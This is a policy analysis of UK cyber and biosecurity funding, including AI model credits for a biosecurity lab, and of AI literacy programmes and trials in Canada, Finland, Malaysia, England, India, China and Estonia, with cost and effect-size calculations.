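Many attackers can break in without finding a new software flaw. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* argues that the main risk to companies is their failure to update systems or take basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. James Mackay, whose company MetaCompliance offers security training, told Professional Security that many attacks start with human error. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is hard to dispute, because an employee who types a password into a fake website can let an attacker in even if the company's software has no flaws.

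The government's reply came six months before the Budget. In April it announced £90 million over three years to improve cyber resilience, including among small and medium-sized businesses. According to the UK government (2026), the money will go through existing DSIT and NCSC schemes. It will help organisations meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security. The government also invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge, for which they have to do three things, as the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* explains:

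- make cyber security a responsibility of the board
- join the NCSC's free Early Warning service
- require Cyber Essentials certificates across their supply chains.

Britain has about 5.5 million small and medium-sized businesses, so £30 million a year is only a little over £5 for each. That could pay for warnings and advice to many businesses or practical help for only a few. Supply-chain requirements may have more effect for less public money, because a large customer can insist on a certificate before it signs a contract. The suppliers then bear the cost, which some may struggle to afford.

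The PHP case supports both sides of the argument. On 17 October, no patch was available, so even organisations with perfect habits could not have installed one. After 21 October, many of the organisations still at risk were running versions they should have replaced years before. A national centre can warn the owner of an old server but usually cannot update it. Spending on advanced defences will therefore achieve less if organisations continue to neglect basic updates.

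The value of each defence also depends on who is attacking. The NCSC handles about four nationally significant incidents a week, most of them now from hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Governments have the resources to search for unknown flaws, although they may still use a stolen password when that is easier. Basic security measures offer the most protection against ordinary criminals, while NERV and the Shield are more likely to help against well-funded attackers.

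### How surveillance detects an outbreak

The biosecurity money is also meant to shorten the time between the start of an attack and the response. Some people fear that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but surveillance can detect natural outbreaks too.

Traditional disease surveillance starts when a patient sees a doctor, who sends a sample to a laboratory. If the laboratory identifies a notable disease, it informs the health agency, which checks whether there are more cases than usual. Every step takes time, and the system can miss an outbreak if the symptoms look like flu and nobody orders the right test.

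Testing sewage can speed up detection, because infected people shed many kinds of pathogen before they see a doctor. In 2022 the UK Health Security Agency found poliovirus in several samples of London sewage before anyone was known to be paralysed. Health officials then offered children in London an extra dose of polio vaccine. The agency did not need advanced AI to find the virus, because it already knew which one to look for.

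A new or altered pathogen is harder to find. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample and compare it with databases of known organisms. AI could help in the following ways:

- It could recognise a sequence that matches no known pathogen but has features typical of one.
- It could combine weak signals, such as a slight rise in hospital visits and an unusual sequence in local sewage.
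- It could suggest which vaccines or drugs might work, so that researchers know what to test first.

Earlier detection is valuable because infections can multiply quickly. If the number of infections doubles every *d* days, detecting an outbreak at *N*₁ infections and not at a larger number *N*₂ saves

*d* × log₂(*N*₂ / *N*₁)

days. With a doubling time of four days, detection at 1,000 infections and not at 8,000 saves 4 × 3 = 12 days.

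A more sensitive system will also produce more false alarms. Suppose an agency tests sewage at 100 sites every day and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. It would get about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If dangerous outbreaks are rare, almost every alarm will be false, and staff may stop taking them seriously. AI helps only if it detects outbreaks earlier without overwhelming the people who check the alarms. The agency could require a second sample from the same site before it acts, but it would then lose some of the time it had gained.

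AI also cannot find a pathogen in a sample that nobody has collected. The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures may therefore matter as much as the larger sum for the AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye notes that the government has yet to publish details of the lab's remit and operations. It is unclear, for example, whether the lab will collect its own data or only analyse data from hospitals and sewage works.

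### Model credits

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in model credits, twice its public funding. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* says the credits are for the companies' own models. So they can pay for an AI model to analyse a genetic sequence, but not for sequencing machines or for staff to collect sewage samples and check the results.

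The credits are probably worth less than they appear. "Up to" leaves open how much the companies will provide, and the value may be based on ordinary prices. If it costs a company 40p to supply £1 of credits, a gift of £200 million costs it £80 million. The lab may also struggle to use them all. Spread over five years, the credits come to £40 million a year, or £400,000 for each researcher in a lab of 100. The lab would need to run AI agents on a large scale to spend that, and its staff would have to check the agents' work.

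The credits still let the lab test expensive ideas without reducing its staff budget, and the companies bear part of the cost of a danger that their products may increase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that no company can deal sufficiently with threats such as new pathogens on its own. But a lab that builds its methods around two companies' models may have to pay full price once the credits run out. The credits also create a conflict of interest, as company money does in the Alignment Project.

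Foreign control is another risk. The credits come from two American companies, although Narayan said in the announcement of the package that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The White House could ask the companies to withhold models from the lab, as it did with AISI in September. Support from Google DeepMind and the London company Basecamp Research reduces the lab's dependence a little. The lab could reduce it further by designing its software to work with different models and keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve.

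The lab will also need strong security. Developers often block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, so the researchers may need versions of the models with weaker filters. Someone who broke into the lab could then steal a powerful model and data on which pathogens are hardest to detect.

### Who should run the work

A research agency such as DARPA is good at testing whether a new method works. It can offer prizes, accept failures and end a project after two years. It is less suited to running a service that must respond to attacks every night, or to maintaining software for decades.

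The NCSC has the staff and contacts for such a service. It knows how hostile states operate, already sends out warnings and can ask other agencies for secret information. However, it is part of GCHQ, which also spies on foreign governments and can use unknown software flaws to do so. In 2018 GCHQ published how it decides whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret. NERV could find far more flaws than before, so it would face this choice more often. It could reassure the public by publishing each year how many flaws it found and what share it reported, without describing those it kept secret.

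A health agency has an advantage in biological surveillance because it can act on a warning by testing contacts, informing doctors and organising vaccinations. Hospitals may also share patients' data more readily with one than with an intelligence agency. AISI understands what AI models can do, but it has no network for collecting samples and no power to organise a medical response. The Treasury did not say which public body will run the AI Biosecurity Lab. If the lab is separate from the health agency, the two will need to agree in advance who checks an alarm and who can act on it at night or at a weekend.

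## Teaching adults about AI: national courses and public libraries

Secure software does not protect someone who believes a faked voice on the telephone or follows a chatbot's bad medical advice. Some governments therefore pay to teach AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to understand, judge and use AI systems. Canada began a national programme in 2026. Finland has offered a free course since 2018. The course has attracted more than two million people, but there is little evidence of what they do differently afterwards.

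### Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative

Canada launched its National AI Literacy Initiative on 9 September 2026. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research institute in Edmonton, leads the work under a partnership worth C$13 million, according to Government of Canada (2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) describes three free courses:

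- Essentials for Students is a three-hour online course for students at colleges and universities that join a consortium led by Amii.
- Essentials for Educators gives schoolteachers six chapters of training, with material for their classrooms.
- Essentials for Canadians is for the general public.

The government expects to reach up to a million students and more than 50,000 teachers. If it does, it will spend about C$12 per person, or less if people taking the public course are also counted. That would not pay for much tutoring, but an online course costs very little to provide to each additional student.

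It is unclear what "reach" means in the government's target of a million. According to Amii (2026), the consortium already had 61 institutions with more than 900,000 students when the government announced the initiative. If the government counts every student at a member institution, it was about 90% of the way to its target before anyone took the new course. If it counts only students who finish the course, progress will be much slower. Earlier in 2026, Amii was aiming for more than 125,000 students a year, and at that pace a million would take eight years.

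The start of the public course is also less definite than the minister's promise suggests. *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month* (Cole, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised a 90-minute course for "every single Canadian" would start in December. According to Amii's announcement, community organisations will offer the course from 4 December, and their feedback will help shape a later version open to everyone online.

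According to Amii's *Being AI-ready starts here*, the student course introduces basic AI concepts without technical language, then teaches students to write prompts, judge the answers, and recognise risks such as bias and misinformation. Students also have to look up their own institution's rules on AI. The course follows a UNESCO framework of AI skills and leaves out programming and engineering.

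A three-hour course has time for about six half-hour topics. In half an hour, a nursing student could learn that a chatbot builds its answers from patterns in text, watch it invent a reference, and check two or three other answers herself. She would not have time to learn which mistakes chatbots tend to make about drug doses. Amii is developing extra material that lecturers can use in their own classes in subjects such as nursing, journalism and chemistry. This material may be more useful than the common course, because checking an answer usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

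The initiative does not yet have a clear measure of success. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, asked Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, how to tell whether an average Canadian is "AI literate". He replied that he was not sure he had a specific metric, and that the aim was to give people "agency". That aim is reasonable but needs a test. Amii could, for example, show people ten chatbot answers, four of them wrong, and record which ones they accept before the course and again three months later.

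### Elements of AI

Finland's course, Elements of AI, is much longer. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, launched it in 2018. Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI* puts the study time at 30 to 60 hours. The six chapters cover what AI is, how it solves problems, its applications, machine learning, neural networks and the effects on society. Learners read the text, answer questions and mark one another's written answers. To get a certificate, they must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half right.

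In December 2019, while Finland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it offered the course to every member state, aiming to teach the basics of AI to 1% of EU citizens, about 4.5 million people. Finland's employment ministry provided the initial funding, and the European Commission translated the course. The University of Helsinki valued the initiative at over €1.5 million, and The Nomad Today, a small news site, reported the cost as €1,679,000.

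By spring 2021, 244,902 people in the EU had enrolled, or 0.055% of the population, according to FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*. Only 15.9% of them finished. The cost was therefore about €7 per person enrolled and €43 per person who finished. Both costs are rough because the enrolment total includes countries that already had the course, and many more people have enrolled since. Aschemann reports more than two million registrations worldwide by July 2026. Even two million registrations in the EU alone would be less than half of the target.

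Enrolment figures can be mistaken for completion figures. Heintz and Roos (2021), in *Elements of AI*, counted just over 80,000 people worldwide who had finished the course by May 2021, out of 680,000 who had started. The university's rector said that year that about 2% of Finns had completed it, which would be about 110,000 people. The Finnish Government's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans* describes the 2% as people who had "attended" the course, which is more plausible.

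Heintz and Roos also report that Elements of AI had a completion rate of 11.9% worldwide and 19.4% in Sweden, compared with an average of 3.1% for courses on edX, a large online platform. Linköping University in Sweden offered credits for the course, and 48% of the students who registered for them passed, though some had already finished the online part when they registered.

The cost of Canada's programme depends heavily on which of these rates it matches. The table assumes that 1.05 million students and teachers start a course:

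| Completion rate | Share who finish | Cost for each person who finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Average edX course | 3.1% | C$399 |
| Elements of AI, worldwide | 11.9% | C$104 |
| Elements of AI, Sweden | 19.4% | C$64 |
| Elements of AI for credit, Linköping | 48% | C$26 |
| Everyone finishes | 100% | C$12 |

Canada's three-hour course will probably do better than the Finnish course did worldwide, because it takes much less time and colleges can make it part of a class.

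The people who take Elements of AI are fairly varied. About 40% are women, a quarter are over 45, and the Swedish students who sought credits were aged 18 to 83. But anyone who volunteers for at least 30 hours of study is probably already curious about AI, and the people who most need help recognising scams may never enrol.

Smaller courses may find it easier to retain such people. The Central Baltic Programme's *FinEstAI Training Programme Achieves Exceptionally High Completion Rate*, which is the project's own account, reports that almost everyone finished a two-month course for Finnish and Estonian women over 50, and that nearly 100 women came to the closing event. A course for 100 people can offer personal attention that would be impossible with 680,000.

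Students at Linköping gave Elements of AI an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 in 2020. That rating doesn't measure whether they understand AI better than similar people who did not take the course, or whether they make better decisions. The course is eight years old, but evidence on those questions is still hard to find.

### Free subscriptions in Malaysia

Malaysia has chosen to pay for AI use more directly. In July 2026 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, urged young people to accept a government offer of free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). He said the offer would help create an "AI Nation". At a typical consumer price of $20 a month, the subscriptions would cost $240 a person each year, or $24 million in total, although a government could probably negotiate a discount. The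 $240 is more than 20 times what Canada plans to spend on each student.

Subscriptions have some educational value because people learn a tool partly by using it, and a student from a poor family gets the same tool as richer classmates. But users learn only from the chatbot's mistakes that they notice. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar law and receives a confident wrong answer may conclude that the chatbot is reliable. Requiring subscribers to take a short lesson would help.

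The public-good argument for subscriptions is also weak, because a company can easily exclude people who don't pay, and most of the benefit goes to the user and the company. Canada's national AI strategy similarly promises every college and university student access to "trusted AI agents", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

### Trials of knowledge and persuasion

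Someone who can explain how a chatbot works may still believe its wrong answers or fail to recognise a fake photograph. Trials therefore need to measure separately what people know, whether they can spot false content, and how well they judge when to rely on AI advice.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested an online game in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word in a text, then imitates sample answers, then chooses between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. The game also shows how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals.

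The researchers randomly assigned American adults to play the game or to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed the results of 274 people. Players then rated their own AI literacy at an average of 55.2 out of 70 on a ten-question scale, compared with 51.4 for the video group. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. However, people who have just finished a lesson may feel more knowledgeable than they are.

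The trial also measured behaviour. Each participant talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower for people who had played the game. This does not mean that the chance was 42% lower. If the chatbot persuaded half of the video group, the odds were 1, and a 42% reduction makes them 0.58. The chance for players is then

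0.58 / (1 + 0.58) ≈ 37%

so the game would have protected about 13 people in every 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% reduction in the odds to a 66% reduction, so the true effect may be very small. The researchers tested people straight after the lesson, and the effect could fade within days.

More resistance is not always better, because the main result combines the charity with the unexplained request for money, and turning down a good cause does not necessarily show better judgement.

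Evaluations of longer courses often compare participants before and after. In Cyprus, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues taught an online course for the public with lectures, live sessions and assignments. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished. The researchers found statistically significant changes in measures of AI literacy and attitudes to AI. But this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of whatever else participants heard about AI in the meantime, and the people who dropped out, about half of those registered, may have been learning least.

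### Trials of detecting false content

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on recognising AI-generated images. One was a written list of typical errors, such as inconsistent lighting or impossible anatomy, and another added pictures to the list. The rest were a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates images. The 1,200 American participants, including a control group, then judged whether 15 images were real or fake.

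The lessons improved the detection of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without making people more suspicious of real ones. The second result matters as much as the first, because some earlier lessons had made people doubt real images too. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 images a person sees are fake. A lesson that raises her detection rate by 13 points helps her catch two or three more fakes. If it also makes her doubt an extra 5% of the real images, she will wrongly reject 49 more of them.

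A government that pays for a single lesson cannot assume that the improvement will last. Geissler and colleagues point out that most research on lessons against misinformation has measured only immediate effects. The visual clues also go out of date as image generators improve. It may be better to teach habits that work even when a fake is perfect, such as calling a relative back on a known number before sending money.

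### Trials of reliance on AI advice

Sound reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A lesson that only lowers people's trust may not achieve this. Suppose that a chatbot answers 90% of a person's questions correctly and that she would answer 60% correctly by herself. If she always follows the chatbot, she is right 90% of the time. If a lesson makes her ignore half of its answers at random, she is right only

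0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

of the time. To do better than 90%, she has to learn which answers to doubt.

The closest trial to this kind of teaching is *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, which dealt with health questions. Researchers randomly assigned people to see an animation, a set of images or control material. The animation and images explained which questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT. People who saw either one knew more about ChatGPT's limitations and trusted it less than the control group did. They were also less inclined to ask it for a diagnosis, an interpretation of test results or personal advice on treatment, but about as willing to ask safer questions. The animation worked better than the images.

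However, this trial measured what people intended to ask. Researchers did not give participants a mix of right and wrong answers to see which they would follow, either in this trial or in those of the game and the image lessons. The health researchers call their evidence preliminary and expect the necessary skills to change as the technology advances.

Canada could fill this gap cheaply, because it is introducing its public course in stages. Amii could invite 4,000 volunteers and offer the course to a random half immediately and to the rest three months later. Before the second half started, everyone would take a test in which they had to decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.5 percentage points between the two groups' pass rates. Paying each volunteer C$32 would take about 1% of the C$13 million budget.

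### Public libraries

A public library can reach people who would never sign up for an online course. It is free to enter and often has computers, and its staff already help visitors with email and official forms. The United States has about 17,000 library locations. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 78% of American adults said that public libraries help them find trustworthy and reliable information, although fewer than half had visited one in the previous year. The survey took place years before ChatGPT was released, and people who trust a library's books may not trust its advice on AI.

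Librarians know how to check where a claim comes from, which is a large part of what a class on chatbots should teach. Many will still need training in how AI works, and more training as the tools change. Libraries can reduce this burden by having small groups study prepared material together, with a librarian who guides the discussion but does not need to be an expert. New York University developed one such course, We Are AI, with Queens Public Library and other partners.

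*We Are AI* (2025) describes two rounds of the course in 2023, with 15 and 26 participants. Participants rated their understanding of responsible AI out of 10, and the average rose from 4.1 to 6.3 in the summer round and from 4.2 to 5.9 in the autumn. Only 30 people completed both surveys, and the ratings were self-assessments. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. The results are encouraging enough to justify a proper trial, but they are weak evidence of how well the course would work across a whole library system.

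Libraries can reach large numbers of people only slowly. If every American library location taught a different group of 12 people each week for 40 weeks a year, the classes would reach about eight million people, roughly 3% of adults. If each class took four hours of staff time at $40 an hour, it would cost about $13 a person, not much more than Canada's online course. But the total would be $109 million a year, and libraries would have to find the staff.

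In the United States, most of this money would have to come from local taxes, because local governments provide more than four-fifths of public libraries' income. A library in a poor town may therefore be unable to afford what one in a richer town can. The main federal source is the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), which gives the states about $180 million a year. States often spend it on shared services such as staff training and databases.

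In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS) to reduce its work to the minimum required by law. The agency put nearly all its staff on leave and cancelled many grants. The Associated Press reported that spring that Maine's state library had laid off employees and Mississippi had suspended an e-book service. Twenty-one states sued. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that dismantling the agency was unlawful, and the agency restored the grants in December. By then, libraries had spent months not knowing whether the money would return, which makes it hard to hire a teacher or plan a year of classes. A state that wants libraries to teach AI literacy would do better to pay for the basic programme itself and use federal money for extras.

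Companies also pay for library classes. Decoder, a Canadian technology news site, reports that Google started a $13 million fund in 2025 to teach AI skills to more than two million Canadians. This fund is separate from the government's C$13 million. The Toronto Public Library is one of four organisations that receive money from Google's fund, and uses it to offer free AI classes it might not otherwise afford. A library that accepts the money should still control what it teaches, including when not to use Google's products.

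### Is AI literacy a form of promotion?

A government that wants people to use more AI may not be the best judge of what they should learn about it. Under its strategy, Canada aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. Cole describes the literacy courses as central to the government's efforts to increase adoption and trust. Amii also argues on its website that wider AI literacy would help close an adoption gap that costs $16 billion a year. According to Amii (2025), the student programme that became part of the national initiative began with a $5 million grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

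These interests could influence a course even if everything in it is true. A course might spend an hour on writing better prompts and five minutes on tasks chatbots are unsuitable for. Amii tells students that its course will help them "enhance productivity" and make them "future-ready" job candidates. The course also teaches them to question AI's answers, so it is more than an advertisement, but outsiders should check the balance.

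Trust would be a particularly bad measure of a course's success. The health lessons improved people's knowledge of ChatGPT's limits but lowered their trust in it. In the trial by Fan and colleagues, trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both the game and the video discussed what AI cannot do. If Canada judged its courses by whether they increase trust, it might drop the most effective lessons.

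Linke rejects the idea that people worry about AI only because they do not understand it. He told BetaKit that they have real concerns, and that basic knowledge would improve discussions of subjects such as data centres. The government also says that its courses should help people question AI where it does not serve them. These are good answers if the government is willing to count a well-founded decision not to use AI as a success. It could show this willingness by paying a university with no stake in AI adoption to evaluate the courses, and promising to publish the results even if graduates use AI less.

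Literacy campaigns may also shift responsibility from companies to users. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to empty her bank account, a government that has offered her a 90-minute course may feel less pressure to act against the bank or the company that supplied the voice software. This would be unfair, since people who have taken a course still make mistakes and may forget what they learned.

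Besides teaching adults about AI, Canada promises in its strategy to strengthen privacy protection (including against deepfakes), set safety rules for social media and chatbots, and have the Canadian AI Safety Institute do more testing of models. Teaching is still useful alongside these measures, because people already use chatbots and no law will remove every error. The government can give responsibility for preventing each kind of harm to whoever is best placed to do it. For example, a bank can delay suspicious transfers for all its customers, but only the user can decide whether a chatbot's summary of a contract is good enough to rely on before signing.

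## Teaching children about AI: school curricula

Adult courses mostly reach people who sign up for them, but schools can teach almost every child. In November 2026 the British government announced that schools in England would teach children from the age of five about misinformation, algorithms and AI-generated content. India, China and Estonia have chosen different approaches. There is little evidence yet on whether any of these approaches makes children better at judging AI.

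### England's new curriculum

The reform follows an independent review led by the education professor Becky Francis, which reported in November 2025. The UK Government's *Government Response Curriculum and Assessment Review* accepted the review's recommendations on school subjects. It promised that pupils would learn from a young age how people train computers on data, and would later learn about bias in technology.

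A year later, the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul to “equip young people for their fast-changing future”* (2026) outlined how the lessons would develop. Primary pupils will learn to recognise misleading content. Secondary pupils will learn about bias and about how algorithms and AI-generated content affect the information they see.

Several subjects will share this work. According to *Reformed school curriculum will feature AI media literacy and a new computing*, a summary by BCS, the professional body for IT, the review made computing the main subject for digital skills and assigned the checking of online content to citizenship and online harms to relationships and health education. English will cover emotive language and short-lived texts such as social media posts. If a fake video of a politician spreads, for instance, pupils could learn in computing how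 a program made it, in English how its wording provokes anger, and in citizenship how to check whether the event happened. However, each teacher might assume that a colleague has covered the topic.

The government also plans new qualifications. A broader computing GCSE, one of the exams pupils usually take at 16, will replace the one in computer science. It will keep programming and add practical work with data and AI. "Data and AI" is on a provisional list of vocational GCSEs in FE News' *New Vocational GCSEs in AI, Engineering and Healthcare lead first Curriculum Overhaul*. In 2025 the government also said it would explore a qualification in data science and AI for students aged 16 to 18.

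These exams may attract few pupils. Computer Weekly's *Government to broaden ‘narrow’ computing curriculum* reports that 20% of boys and 6% of girls take GCSE computer science. Entries in England, Wales and Northern Ireland fell by 7.1% to 85,096 in 2026, according to *AI may be turning pupils off studying GCSE computing* (Kershaw, 2026). The head of one exam board suggested that pupils may think AI has made coding unnecessary, though he called this speculation. Unless the new exam is far more popular than the old one, most children will learn about AI only in their compulsory lessons.

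### A slow timetable

The government plans to publish the final curriculum in summer 2027. Schools will teach it from September 2028, and the updated GCSEs will follow in phases from September 2029. Pupils in Year 10 (aged 14 or 15) at the time of the announcement will finish their GCSEs before the new lessons start. The first pupils who can take an updated GCSE were in Year 7 at that point and will sit it in 2031.

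The preparations are already behind schedule. In June 2026 a minister said that the public consultation would open in September and the final version would appear in spring 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Curriculum* (2026). The consultation opened on 30 November, and publication moved to the summer. The starting date for schools stayed the same, so they will have about three terms to prepare rather than the four the government had promised.

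AI will change a great deal in the 22 months between the announcement and the first lessons. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, for example, more than tripled in eight months. The curriculum also has to last much longer than those 22 months, because a child who enters Year 1 in September 2028 will take GCSEs in 2039, 12 years after the government publishes it.

There are good reasons not to rush, since thousands of schools have to rewrite their lessons and a mistake in a national curriculum affects millions of children. The government considered introducing the changes in stages but decided this could cause more disruption. It is considering "light-touch updates" between full reviews, especially in computing. These could help if they don't each need a long consultation.

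### What will last and what will date

The timetable matters less if the curriculum concentrates on ideas that change slowly:

| Likely to last | Likely to date |
|---|---|
| A system that learns from data can repeat the gaps and errors in the data | Which menus and settings a particular chatbot has |
| A fluent answer can be false | Which questions today's chatbots get wrong |
| Independent sources can confirm or contradict a claim | Which visual errors give away a fake image |
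| A company chooses what its algorithm promotes | Which apps are popular with teenagers |

A teacher can use a set of cards to explain how AI systems learn from data. Suppose the cards show ten red apples and ten green pears, and some pupils act as a machine that has to find a rule for telling the fruits apart. One pupil sorts them by colour and another by shape, and both get all 20 right. The teacher then shows them ten green apples. The pupil who uses colour calls them all pears, while the pupil who uses shape makes no mistakes. The class learns that a system can do perfectly on its training examples and still have learned the wrong rule, which will still be true of the systems people use in 2039.

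Checking a claim is a similarly durable skill because it does not depend on spotting flaws in a picture. A pupil who sees a shocking picture can look for the original source, find out who runs the account that posted it, and see whether independent news organisations report the same event.

Teachers and pupils seem to want this kind of content. Participants at a January 2026 meeting, described in the National Centre for Computing Education's *Shaping the future of the computing curriculum*, wanted lessons on how AI systems work and use data, as well as how to use them. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *What students and teachers in England want from a computing curriculum* draws on discussions in three cities. It recommends keeping programming and algorithms central and cutting outdated details.

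But children need some practice with current tools, because a principle is hard to apply to something they have never used. The government could put the principles in the curriculum and leave the examples to teaching materials. Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lessons, could then replace an outdated example without waiting for a national review.

Eynon (2025), an Oxford professor who studies education and the internet, wants schools to prepare young people to shape AI rather than just use it. In a citizenship lesson, for example, pupils could debate whether their own school should use AI to mark homework and what evidence they would want first, a debate that would still be useful after the marking software had changed.

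### Three other designs

India has a much shorter course. On 23 October 2026 its national curriculum body, NCERT, released a 20-hour module for Classes 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18). Business News This Week (2026) describes five units: AI in everyday life, how machines learn from data, the limits of AI, data privacy, and how to use AI tools effectively. Pupils also learn to identify deepfakes and to question a chatbot's answer before sharing it.

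Schools can teach the module with or without digital devices, which is important in India, where about a third of schools have no computer. This also suits the subject, since an exercise like the one with the fruit cards costs almost nothing. However, pupils without devices cannot test a chatbot themselves, so they have to rely on the teacher to tell them how convincing its mistakes are.

According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, a new framework from China's education ministry adds AI literacy to the national systems for judging the quality of schools and assessing pupils. Primary schools are to concentrate on practical experience, lower secondary schools on working with AI, and upper secondary schools on using it in new ways to solve complex problems. Local authorities must develop their own approaches and monitor misuse.

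An official warned against turning these aims into new exam requirements, which would add to pupils' workload. This will be hard to avoid, because an authority that judges schools by their pupils' AI literacy gives head teachers a reason to drill pupils for the assessment. China could reduce the pressure by testing a random sample of pupils anonymously. The ministry would then learn how well a province was doing without marking individual pupils or ranking schools.

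Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025, with plans to provide about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers with AI tools, including a version of ChatGPT for education. The name refers to Tiger Leap, the programme that brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. According to early reports, the first year's budget was about €3 million, or roughly €130 per person. That is about 16 times what Canada plans to spend on each student or teacher, but the Estonian budget covers software and teacher training as well as lessons.

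The four designs leave different questions open:

| | Who teaches | Training and money | How success is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Teachers of computing, citizenship, English and health education | State-funded training in computing, but no costed plan for the whole reform | GCSEs, for pupils who take them |
| India | Probably existing teachers, as no specialists are mentioned | No figures announced | No test announced |
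| China | Left to local authorities | No figures announced | Assessments of schools and pupils |
| Estonia | Teachers of ordinary subjects | Training for teachers, with costs shared by the state and private donors | University researchers study pupils' learning |

Estonia's design makes it clearest who needs training, because every teacher whose pupils have a chatbot must decide when they may use it. It also depends most on companies, which gain future customers when a school introduces children to their products. Because the programme offered access to whole year groups at once, researchers cannot compare these pupils with similar Estonian pupils who were not offered it. Introducing the tools in half of the schools a year earlier than in the rest would have allowed that comparison.

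### Evidence from trials in schools

Controlled trials have tested parts of these designs, but not a whole national curriculum. The strongest support for teaching children to check claims comes from a trial in the Indian state of Bihar, reported in *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran it with a state agency and about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. A randomly chosen group attended classes on health misinformation over four months.

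The pupils who took these classes became better than the control group at telling true information from false, and the benefit was still there four months later. It also extended to political claims, which the classes had not covered. Their parents, who had not attended, improved too. Wider benefits of this kind justify public money. The trial did not test whether pupils could judge a chatbot's answers. A dedicated series of classes may also work better than the same content spread across three or four school subjects.

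*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria that comes closer to teaching with AI. The trial offered secondary pupils six weeks of after-school sessions in which they practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Pupils who were offered the sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, and 0.23 higher on English alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.31 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

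Part of the gain may have come from the extra hours of teaching, since the control group had no after-school sessions. A future trial could separate the two effects by giving the control group the same hours with a teacher but no chatbot.

Access without guidance can do harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and a third had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI:

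| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot seem to have copied its answers instead of learning the method. The model was an early version of GPT-4, and newer ones may behave differently, but better answers do not remove the temptation to copy. Pupils could get higher marks for work done with AI while learning less, so researchers evaluating Estonia's programme need to test pupils without it.

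England has time to run a trial before September 2028. Suppose that the government chose 100 schools in summer 2027 and had a random half of them teach the new AI content a year early, then tested 50 pupils in each. Pupils in the same school resemble one another, which makes the sample less informative than 5,000 unrelated pupils. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

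where *m* is the number of pupils tested per school and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, and the 5,000 pupils count as about 850. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.19 standard deviations. Testing twice as many pupils in each school would hardly help, but doubling the number of schools would lower that figure to about 0.14.

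### The PISA test in 2029

In 2029 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) will add an assessment of media and AI literacy to PISA, which compares how 15-year-olds in dozens of countries perform in reading, mathematics and science. Pupils will work in a simulated environment with versions of the internet, social media and generative AI tools. The test is meant to measure whether they can judge how credible and useful information is, understand how digital and AI tools influence it, and use the tools responsibly to create and share content.

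Unlike a self-rating, the simulation can reveal when a pupil who claims to check sources shares a false story without opening a second page. But the OECD has to set the tasks well before the test and keep them the same for every country, so the simulated tools may look dated by 2029. A country's average score can't show whether its curriculum caused the result, because pupils also learn about AI at home and from friends.

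The 2029 test comes too early to judge England's reform. Pupils who take it will have had little more than a year of the new secondary lessons and none of the new primary ones. PISA 2025 results came out in September 2026, so results from the 2029 test are unlikely before autumn 2030. If England takes part, its score will be most useful as a baseline for a later round.

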